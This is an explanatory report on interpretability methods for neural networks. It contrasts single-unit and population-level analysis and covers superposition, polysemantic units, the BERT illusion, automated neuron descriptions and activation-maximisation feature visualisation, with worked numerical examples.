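# Single-unit and population-level analysis of neural network representations

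## Two ways to read the same activations

Single-unit analysis and population-level analysis are two ways to study what happens inside an artificial neural network. The network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. In single-unit analysis, a researcher picks one entry in that list and looks for the inputs that make it large. In population-level analysis, the researcher treats the whole list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry and looks at where the points for different inputs lie. Both approaches belong to interpretability, the field in which researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, and both have older counterparts in neuroscience.

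Much of the interest in comparing single-unit and population-level analysis comes from two phenomena that people often confuse. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more properties of the input than it has units. Superposition is a claim about the whole layer, and it is much harder to establish than polysemanticity, which a researcher can observe in one unit.

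### The activation matrix

Both approaches start from the same data. A researcher runs a set of inputs through the network and records one layer's activations in a table called the activation matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. A unit is one coordinate of the layer. In a feed-forward layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result, a unit is a neuron. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, it is a channel. In a language model, an input usually means one token (a word or piece of a word) in its context, so a page of text fills several hundred rows.

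A column holds one unit's activations across all inputs. A researcher can sort it to find the inputs that activate the unit most, or plot it against a property of the inputs, such as the angle of a line in an image, to obtain the unit's tuning. Neither analysis uses the other columns. A row holds the whole layer's activations for one input. Researchers compare rows to find which inputs produce similar vectors, how far apart groups of vectors lie, and along which directions the vectors spread out most. The pattern of distances between rows is the layer's representational geometry.

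A column does not show which other units were active at the same time, so a property that only a combination of units carries will not be clear from it. The distance between two rows adds up the contributions of all the units, so it does not show how much each one contributed. Rotating the axes would change the columns but none of the distances.

### Features, directions and axes

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or an image containing a dog's snout. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider several definitions and lean towards defining a feature as a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, whether or not it has one in the network being studied.

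The usual assumption is that features act on a layer by addition. When feature *i* is present with strength fᵢ, it adds fᵢ times a fixed vector wᵢ to the layer's activations. That vector is the feature direction, and the activation vector h is the sum over all the features present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports support for a weak form, in which some features work this way, and substantial evidence against the strong form, in which all of them do. Superposition, as used below, needs only the weak form, and only for the features in question.

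A feature direction may run along one axis, so that a single unit carries the feature, or between axes, so that several units carry it together. There is reason to expect directions to line up with units if the network treats the axes differently from every other direction, in which case the layer has a privileged basis. A feed-forward layer does this by applying a function to each unit separately, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

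A word embedding, the vector that represents a word at the input of a language model, has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by its inverse. The network's outputs stay the same but the embedding's coordinates change, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. Barez and colleagues note that the same is true of a transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. When a representation does have a privileged basis, it makes sense to ask what a single unit responds to, though the answer may not be simple.

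### Three features in two units

An example small enough to check by hand shows how the two readings come apart. Take a layer with two units and three features, with these directions:

- A = (0.5, 0.87)
- B = (−1, 0)
- C = (0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length 1, and any two of them meet at an angle of 120 degrees (0.87 is a rounded √3/2). If a feature is either absent or present at strength 1, some rows of the activation matrix look like this:

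| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| B | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

In its column, unit 1 responds 0.5 to A, 0.5 to C and −1 to B. If A is "the text is in French" and C is "the text mentions a knee injury", the unit is polysemantic, and a reading of 0.5 doesn't show which of the two is present. The rows for the inputs with only A, only B and only C are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 1.73 from the other two, so the whole row distinguishes A from C.

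Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of polysemanticity, in which the unit must respond strongly to two distinct concepts and interventions on its activation must change the network's behaviour with respect to both. Under this definition, a column of the activation matrix can suggest that a unit is polysemantic but cannot establish it, because the matrix records the unit's activations and not their effect on the rest of the network. This report uses the looser and more common definition, which requires only that the unit respond strongly to both concepts.

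The layer is also in superposition. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, and this one holds three. Counting directions is not quite enough to establish superposition, since any plane contains more than two directions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a definition that requires each feature direction to have a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and a single decoding procedure to recover the strength of every feature to within a stated error. They measure the degree of superposition separately, as the number of recoverable features per dimension. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more features than it has room for at right angles.

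The example passes for some inputs. We read off a feature by taking the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. When only A is present, at strength 1, the inner products with A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, which occurs because A's direction overlaps with those of B and C. The ReLU sets them to 0, so the readings are exactly 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

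Errors arise when features occur together. With A and C both present, the vector is (1, 0), and the same procedure returns 0.5 for each, half the true strength. With all three present, the contributions cancel and the vector is (0, 0), the same as for an input with no features, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features seldom coincide.

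### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about how units respond, and superposition is one possible cause of it. If a network has superposition, we can fairly safely infer that it has polysemantic units. Every feature direction has at least one nonzero coordinate, so if there are more features than units, at least two features must share a unit. They might share it with opposite signs, and someone who looked only at large positive activations would then miss one of them. But polysemantic units don't establish superposition, because several other arrangements also produce them.

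The simplest case is a pair of orthogonal features that do not line up with the units. In a layer with two units, feature P might point along (0.71, 0.71) and feature Q along (−0.71, 0.71). Unit 2 responds 0.71 to both, the same kind of response that made unit 1 polysemantic in the three-feature example. But the inner product of P and Q is zero, so a linear readout recovers both at once without interference, and the layer holds no more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues use this case to explain why they define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than units, since a collection of polysemantic units looks the same with or without superposition.

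A layer can develop polysemantic units even when it has enough units to give every feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe 2024 work by Victor Lecomte and others on small networks of this kind. Training starts from random weights, so several features may by chance begin closest to the same unit, and noise or pressure towards sparse activations can then keep them there. Lecomte and his colleagues worked out this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

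Sometimes units respond to a mix of variables because the mix is useful for the computation. Suppose a network has to multiply two unrelated quantities, x and y, using units that can only add their inputs and apply a ReLU. One natural method uses the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with several units together approximating each square. Each of those units responds to x + y or to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find a unit whose activation rises with both and might well call it polysemantic, although the problem has two dimensions and the network needs no more than two.

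Whether a unit counts as polysemantic always depends on which features the observer starts with. Someone who took x + y to be a single feature would call the unit in this last case monosemantic. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no word. To an observer with an ordinary vocabulary, a unit that tracked such a concept would seem to track several unrelated things.

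According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each source contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Superposition may well account for a large part, and many researchers assume it does. But finding many polysemantic neurons in a layer is not enough to determine how many features the layer holds or the angles between them.

### The toy models of 2022

The best evidence that superposition happens at all comes from networks so small that the experimenters knew every feature in advance, because they had put them there. This was the design of Elhage and colleagues. The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which stands for one feature. Every number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A weight matrix W compresses the n numbers into a smaller number m of hidden dimensions, and the transpose of the same matrix expands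 them again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b contains one adjustable constant per feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighting each feature by an importance that the experimenters choose. For comparison, they trained the same network without the final ReLU.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network always kept only the five most important features. The ReLU network did the same when most features were present most of the time, but it began to store more than five as the features became sparser. At first it stored the extra features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, starting with the less important features. Other arrangements appeared when the features were sparser still.

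A calculation in Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity matters so much. Suppose a single unit is available to store two independent binary features, each present with probability p. If the first has direction +1 and the second −1, the unit holds f₁ − f₂. A ReLU on this value recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both are decoded as absent. That happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 1 per feature, so the expected error is 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and always decoding the second as absent gives an expected error of p. Sharing the unit is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its expected error is 50 times smaller.

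This depends on the nonlinearity. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The same logic applies in the larger toy networks. When features are sparse, most of the inputs that matter contain just one active feature. For those inputs, a ReLU removes negative interference without adding error, and a slightly negative b does the same for small positive interference.

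Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature received. For feature *i*, they divided the squared length of its vector by the sum of the squared projections of all features, including *i*, onto its direction. In networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, the values clustered at fractions such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. In the three-feature example, which is a triangle, feature A has length 1, and B and C each project onto it with −0.5, so A receives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension. Together, the three features use exactly the layer's two dimensions.

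These experiments don't measure how much superposition there is in a large model. The experimenters chose the number of features, made them sparse, and in most runs made them independent. Nobody has a list of the features a language model represents, and the features of the world are certainly not independent. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks, and they suspected that the neat polygons were partly a peculiarity of their set-up. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy models with showing that superposition occurs "in at least some situations", which seems about right.

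Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They add that sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for extracting features from a layer, can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large learned set of directions. To demonstrate superposition directly, researchers would have to show that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions, which requires knowing what the features are.

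### The same division in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the choice between studying single cells and studying populations long before language models existed. In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a neuron doctrine for perception in "Single Units and Sensation". In his account, an animal perceives something when a small subset of its many high-level neurons fires, and each of those neurons represents a pattern of events about as complex as a word can name. The doctrine suited the technique of the time, in which researchers lowered an electrode next to one cell, presented stimuli, and plotted the cell's tuning.

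Population coding starts from the fact that many cells respond to a range of things rather than just one. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys and found cells that fired for a wide range of reaching directions. No single cell gave the direction of a reach with any precision. But when they added up the preferred directions of all the cells, weighting each by how strongly it fired, the sum pointed close to where the arm went. As electrodes improved and laboratories began to record from hundreds of cells at once, some neuroscientists adopted what they called a population doctrine, that the basic unit of computation is the population rather than the single neuron. David Barack and John Krakauer gave the two camps their current names in 2021. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition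 by specific neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by spaces of population activity and movement within and between them. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) trace representation engineering, a current programme in AI, to the Hopfieldian view. Its practitioners find the direction for a concept in a model's activations and edit it without first working out what the units do.

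Neuroscientists call their version of the polysemantic unit mixed selectivity, and they view it more favorably. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that nonlinear mixing of task variables in single neurons gives the population's activity more dimensions, which makes it easier for a linear readout to classify combinations of those variables. A. Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma found in 2015 that the kind of mixing they modelled reduces accuracy when the goal is to recover the separate stimuli. Shi and colleagues, who review both results, warn against equating mixed selectivity with superposition, since the models behind them are based on different assumptions about how often features occur and how the brain or network reads them out.

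### Which methods go with which phenomenon

Researchers usually look for polysemantic units with methods that work on one column of the activation matrix. They collect dataset examples, the real inputs that activate the unit most; synthesise an image that activates it even more, called a feature visualisation; or ablate the unit, fixing its activity, often at zero, to see what the network then gets wrong. They tend to study superposition with methods that work on rows: sparse autoencoders; principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions along which activations vary most; and maps such as t-SNE, which draw the rows as points on a page so that near neighbours stay near.

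The pairing is a habit that the definitions do not require. Polysemanticity can be determined from a layer's feature directions, because a unit's response to each feature is one coordinate of that feature's direction. Every single-unit method also works on an arbitrary direction, because projecting each row of activations onto it gives a new column to sort or plot. AI researchers have also used both approaches from early on. Barez and colleagues recall that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton wrote about concepts distributed across many units and also showed that individual neurons in a trained network can encode interpretable features. They also recall that Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to a small language network in 1991.

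A neuron can respond to unrelated images without superposition. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares the four images that most activated one neuron in a vision model with images synthesized by three methods. The images had no common theme, which the paper takes as suggestive of superposition. Superposition could explain this, but so could two orthogonal features that lie between the neuron axes, or features that came to share the neuron by accident of training.

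Single units are still useful for analysis, though superposition might suggest otherwise. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in language models' feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. They also built a method for tracing a model's computation through these neurons. Single units are most likely to be useful in the feed-forward layers because the basis is privileged there.

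## Reading a unit from the inputs that activate it most

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to collect the dataset examples that activate it most. A researcher runs a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation for every image or token, and examines the ten or twenty with the highest activations. If these examples have something in common, the researcher writes it down as a description of the unit, then checks whether the description predicts the unit's activations on inputs not used to write it.

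### From a sorted column to a description

With text, the researcher has to decide how much of the surrounding passage to show and which words to mark. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes the features of sparse autoencoders, removes duplicates so that one much-copied sentence can't fill the list, then keeps up to 12 examples per feature. Each example shows up to 18 tokens on either side of the most active one and marks every stretch of text where the activation reaches at least 60% of that example's maximum.

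People wrote these descriptions by hand until Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the task with GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. For each neuron in the older model GPT-2, GPT-4 read passages along with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then simulated the neuron by predicting its activations on a passage from the explanation alone. The score measured how closely the simulated activations matched the real ones. According to the announcement, republished by AI Singapore (2024), the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those written by humans. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

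In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. Their pipeline drafts several candidate descriptions of each neuron from the inputs that activate it most, then uses a simulator to choose among them. They report that the descriptions match those of a human expert on automated metrics, and that a model with 8 billion parameters can write them cheaply.

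Current explainer prompts are similar. The one in *DLM-Scope* (2026) lists documents from most to least activating, with the activating words marked, and asks for a single sentence that covers most or all of those words without being too specific. Asking for one sentence assumes that the unit has one meaning. If it has two, the explainer will tend to write something vague or omit one of them.

Some pipelines also describe what a unit does to the model's output, which sorting inputs by activation cannot show. *ADAG* (2026) uses separate prompts for the text that activates a neuron and for the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses, each scored from −10 to 10. To sharpen the description, the research group EleutherAI gives its explainer a list of the tokens that a feature promotes.

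### Testing the description

Researchers still use simulation, usually scoring it by the correlation between predicted and true activations. In other tests, the judge makes a choice instead of predicting numbers. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the sparse autoencoder, GPT-4o receives a description and 25 passages (10 top examples and 15 random ones) and picks the ones that activate the feature. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes two matching tests. In one, the judge is given evidence about a neuron and picks the right description out of ten. In the other, it is given a description and ten passages and picks the five that strongly activate the neuron. All ten passages strongly activate some neuron, so the judge cannot succeed just by picking the unusual ones.

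Another kind of test uses newly written text instead of the dataset. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) have a language model write 40 texts that fit a description and 40 that do not. They count the description as faithful if the first set activates the neuron significantly more. This test shows whether the description covers something that activates the neuron, but not whether it leaves anything out.

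### A rare feature behind a common one

Unit 1 in the three-feature example shows how an incomplete description can pass such tests. Feature A (the text is in French) and feature C (it mentions a knee injury) each bring the unit to 0.5. Suppose that A is ten times as common as C in the dataset, and that the two never occur together. All rows with A or C then tie at the top of the column. A top ten drawn from these rows will contain, on average, about nine examples of A and one of C, and in 39% of draws it will contain no C, since (10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.39. Most readers would conclude that the unit detects French and dismiss the knee injury as noise.

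Testing on held-out inputs does little to correct this. If the features are rare, a judge who is given the description "French text" and shown ten top examples and fifteen random ones will typically classify 24 of the 25 correctly. Leaving B aside, the correlation between the presence of A and the unit's activation is about √(10/11), or 0.95. That score is excellent by the usual standards, even though the description omits one of the unit's two positive meanings.

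If A and C sometimes occur together, the description is wrong in a different way, because inputs with both features bring the unit's activation to 1 and rank highest. If A is present in one of every hundred rows and C independently in one of every thousand, we would expect about ten rows in a million to have both, enough to fill the top ten. The description would then be "French text about knee injuries", although either feature activates the unit on its own.

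### The BERT illusion

How common a feature is depends on the dataset, so a unit's apparent meaning can change when the dataset does. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a 2018 language model. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random subset of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence they kept one vector from the final layer and treated its 768 coordinates as neurons.

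The top examples for neuron 221 from the Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering passages were sentences that began with a date and reported an event, such as a record deal or an air battle. Those from the novels described people pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Each list alone would have suggested a clear concept.

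To see how general the effect was, the researchers annotated lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list contained top examples or random sentences. Two annotators read each list, and both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, against 14% of the random lists, so the patterns were mostly not imaginary. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, and lists for random directions in activation space had patterns about as often as lists for neurons, 82% of the time. The samples were small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and the vectors came from the layer's output, where there is less reason to expect the axes to be special than inside a feed-forward layer. Still, a coherent top ten is weak evidence that a particular unit is meaningful.

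Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the layer's geometry. Sentences from one dataset occupy their own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest out in almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other. Another dataset occupies a different region, with different sentences at its edge. Outliers also contribute. For example, one Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But removing the most distant 10% of the sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

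Some meanings were consistent across datasets. The researchers took 915 common tokens, divided each neuron's range into fifths, and checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four datasets, 1.9% of pairs showed one, compared with almost none expected by chance. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

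### Below the top of the range

Top examples also come from only one end of the unit's range, and adding datasets does not fix this. A unit that activates on one token in a hundred will activate 10,000 times in a million tokens, and a top-ten list shows ten of those, which may look different from the rest. An extreme activation often requires a near-perfect match with one feature, while a moderate one can come from a partial match with any of several.

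Avrahamy and colleagues found that descriptions built from top examples explain a neuron's weaker activations less well. They wrote competing descriptions from components of each neuron's weights, found without using activations, and asked a language model which description better explained a given activation for 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The weight-based descriptions did best against those by Choi and colleagues on inputs ranked 100 to 500, where they were preferred in 63% to 69% of comparisons. They nearly tied with a baseline that combined top examples with the tokens linked to the neuron's weights on the top 100 inputs, and did better than it on lower-ranked ones.

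*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used a sort evaluation, which scores a unit by how distinguishable its activating examples are, on neurons and transcoder features in the language model Gemma 3 4B. (A transcoder is a sparse learned replacement for a feed-forward layer.) Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from quantiles across the whole range. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether a neuron is polysemantic because they looked at different parts of its activation range.

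### Splitting a unit's examples into several meanings

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent clusters. If that is typical, it makes sense to describe each cluster separately. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a chain of language-model calls. The first call drafts broad explanations from the top examples and keeps every plausible cue. The next splits the drafts into single conditions, such as "activates on the plus symbol". An embedding model then turns each condition into a vector, a clustering algorithm groups similar ones, and the condition nearest the centre of each group becomes that group's draft description. Finally, a language model revises each description for up to five rounds, generating eight candidates per round and keeping the one whose simulated activations correlate best with the real ones.

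Revision raised the average correlation in every layer tested, by about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 0.517 to 0.619. The baseline was the same pipeline without revision, and the only comparison with an outside method is a set of sample descriptions. The experiment therefore supports revising descriptions against activations, but it does not measure how much splitting them helps.

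The number of meanings is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and just over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. For one Llama neuron, the meanings listed as separate are the town name "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These look like a single concept at three levels of breadth. Liu and colleagues also studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical of the rest.

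*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits the unit itself, mainly in vision models. Before any nonlinearity, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant. For each top example, the method multiplies every incoming activation by its weight to list how much each earlier unit contributed. If dogs and violins both activate the unit, they will probably do so through different earlier units, so the lists should fall into two clusters. The method then creates one subunit per cluster. Each incoming weight goes to the subunits of the clusters for which it matters clearly more than for the others, or is split equally among all the subunits if there are no such clusters. The subunits' weights and constants add up to the original ones, so their activations add up to the original activation.

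On DINOv2, a widely used vision model, DUNE raised a score for the coherence of a unit's top examples from 36.2 for the original units to 64.85 for the subunits, compared with 56.92 for the best of the other methods. A second score measures how well a one-concept description of each unit predicts its activations over the whole evaluation set. It rose from 10.49 to 34.09, slightly above the 33.01 of the best sparse autoencoder. Because this score includes weak activations, the improvement is not confined to the strongest ones. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, whereas most of the learned alternatives reduced it.

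DUNE still starts from top examples, and its clustering algorithm leaves out isolated points. If the top ten for unit 1 contained nine examples of A and one of C, C would not get a subunit. Taking more examples helps if the dataset contains enough of C. The method also treats each unit separately, so subunits of different units may duplicate one another.

### How scoring can hide a second meaning

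Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that common ways of scoring descriptions can make polysemantic features look monosemantic. Their work concerns sparse autoencoders, but researchers also use the same scoring methods for neurons.

In one common test of a feature's description, a judge uses the description to predict whether the feature fires on a given input. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random test set of ordinary size will probably contain neither, so the judge answers "does not fire" every time and gets a perfect score, whether or not the description mentions Los Angeles. For a feature that fires almost everywhere, the test set will contain no negative cases.

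Asking for the size of the activation avoids this problem but has another weakness. The 2023 method divides the range from zero to a feature's maximum into equal bins. If a feature normally stays below 9 but once reaches 100, its ordinary activations all fall into the lowest of ten bins, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

Zhang and Wang propose a ranking test called DAME. They divide inputs into low, middle and high groups by the feature's activations, show the judge one input from each group, and ask it to put the three in order using only the description. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. On 80 synthetic features, they compared each correct description with a false one that reversed the high and middle activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Scoring by binned activation size did so for 67, and tests of whether the feature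 fired did so for at most 22.

They then applied DAME to more than 600 sparse autoencoders and reported separate results for the quarter of features that account for the largest share of total activation. Judges ranked the inputs correctly 61.8% of the time for these features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven designs they tested. It is still unwelcome, because researchers are most likely to rely on the features that contribute most to the representation.

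The ranking test would only partly solve the problem of unit 1. It balances the sample across levels of activation, but ten of every eleven strong examples would still come from A, so a description that omits C would be enough to answer most of the questions correctly.

### What dataset examples are good for, and what they miss

Despite these problems, dataset examples are a sensible place to start. They are real inputs, so whatever a researcher finds in them occurs in practice, and in controlled studies people have predicted a unit's responses better from real images than from synthesised ones. Collecting them takes little computation, since one pass through the dataset records every unit in a layer. The procedure is also essentially the same for text and images, whereas synthesising an input is much harder for text because words cannot change by small steps.

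One blind spot is features that the dataset rarely or never contains. Avrahamy and colleagues recorded activations on 2 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would probably not appear in their data.

Negative activations are also easy to miss because sorting puts them at the bottom of the column, as it does with feature B, which brings unit 1 to −1. This matters because many current language models use gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input and can have a strongly negative activation. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, the input directions that drive a neuron strongly positive and strongly negative are nearly at right angles, so there is little reason to expect the two extremes to mean the same thing. They treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign, and Avrahamy and colleagues write two descriptions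 per neuron. Reading both ends of the sorted column is a similar approach.

Features spread over many units are harder to find this way. Suppose a feature direction of length 1 is spread evenly over 10,000 units. At full strength, the feature raises or lowers each unit's activation by only 0.01, so it will rarely determine which inputs activate a unit most. Sorting the inputs by their projection onto the feature direction would still find the feature, but this requires already knowing the direction, and the activations of individual units reveal almost nothing about it.

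## Synthesising an input that activates a unit

Dataset examples are limited to what the dataset contains, and each one includes things that don't activate the unit. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Activation maximisation, the method behind feature visualisations, tries to avoid both problems by creating an input from scratch and adjusting it until the unit is as active as possible.

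### The search

The problem is to find

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, R(x) is a penalty on inputs that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Researchers call R the regulariser. Dumitru Erhan and others introduced the basic idea in 2009, with very little regularisation.

The search usually starts from an image of random noise. A program runs the image through the network and works out, for every pixel, how much a small change in its value would raise or lower the objective. Together these numbers form the gradient. The program then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the objective:

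xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε(∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x)

Here ε is the step size, and the program recomputes both derivatives at each new image. It stops when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a set number of steps. Training a network is similar, but it changes the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The search reaches a nearby local maximum of the activation, which may not be the global maximum.

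Most of the later studies tested the version of the method in *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. This version usually targets a channel's activation across all positions in the image, but it can also target a single position, a whole layer or any direction in activation space. For example, adding a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions also often produced images that looked meaningful, though less often than single units did.

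An image that strongly activates one unit may also strongly activate others. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximises a classifier's output for "hartebeest" will probably also activate the output for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, and may activate it more. To find what is distinctive about a unit, a researcher can instead maximise its softmax, the exponential of its activation divided by the sum of the exponentials of all activations in the layer.

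### Keeping the image readable

Without a regulariser, the search tends to produce images that look like coloured static, even though the network responds to them strongly. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image, which a classifier labelled "bell pepper" but no person would recognise as a pepper. These images resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The network's design seems to be part of the cause, because convolutional networks shrink the image by skipping or merging positions, and each such step leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

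*Feature Visualization* sorts the remedies into three families. The first penalises high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. Both remove static but also soften real edges.

With transformation robustness, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step. This favours recognisable shapes, which usually still activate the unit after such changes, over patterns that activate it only when every pixel is in exactly the right place.

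The strongest regularisers restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image, and they search over those numbers instead of over pixels. This method gives the most realistic images, but it makes it hard to tell which parts of an image reflect the network under study and which reflect the generator.

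Another approach describes the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase (its position). Magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO, fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases, which keeps the image's overall mix of coarse and fine detail close to that of a photograph. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise the neurons that contribute to a classifier's decision by maximising the sum of their activations.

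Most of these penalties affect only local texture. An image that maximises the "bell pepper" output often contains several scattered shiny green fragments rather than one pepper. Nguyen and colleagues point out two possible explanations. The network may have learned only the local cues, or it may have learned the whole shape, but changing pixels separately makes it easier to add another fragment than to form a whole pepper.

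Every choice of λ biases the result. With no regulariser, the search returns an image that looks like static. With a very strong one, it returns something close to a dataset example, so it is again unclear whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch, which is the ambiguity the method was meant to remove.

### Showing more than one facet

Searches that start from different noise often produce similar images, so a unit that responds to two different things may appear to respond to only one. *Feature Visualization* addresses this by optimising several images at once and penalising similarity between them. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels i and j is the product of their activations at each position, summed over all positions. The matrix records which channels are active in the same places and roughly summarises the image's texture and style.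 For every pair of images, the program then subtracts the cosine similarity between their matrices from the objective.

This changed the interpretation of one unit whose ordinary visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Another unit's images included cats, foxes and car bodies, so that unit is a clear candidate for being polysemantic.

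The diversity term can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, to make the images differ, and it may not divide them where a person would. For a unit that responded to balls, it produced several kinds of ball but did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. An alternative is to cluster the dataset images first and start one search from the average image of each cluster. This gives more natural divisions but can only find facets that the dataset contains.

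### A blend in the three-feature example

Unit 1 in the three-feature example shows why a second meaning can be hard to recover. Its activation is

a = 0.5f_A − f_B + 0.5f_C

where each f is the strength of a feature, between 0 and 1. Suppose that the search can adjust the three strengths directly and starts with all of them near zero. Increasing A or C raises the activation at the same rate, and increasing B lowers it. The search therefore increases A and C together until both reach 1 and leaves B at 0. The optimum scores 1.0, twice what either A or C scores alone. With the meanings used earlier, this is a French text about a knee injury.

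The same blend can mislead a researcher who sorts a dataset, but only if A and C sometimes occur together. The search can return the blend even if they never do, because it can build inputs that nobody has written.

A regulariser can remove the blend. If R = f_A f_C, which penalises inputs that contain both features, an input with both features scores 1 − λ, while an input with only one scores 0.5. When λ is above 0.5, the best input therefore contains A alone or C alone. But a single search finds only one of these, depending on where it starts.

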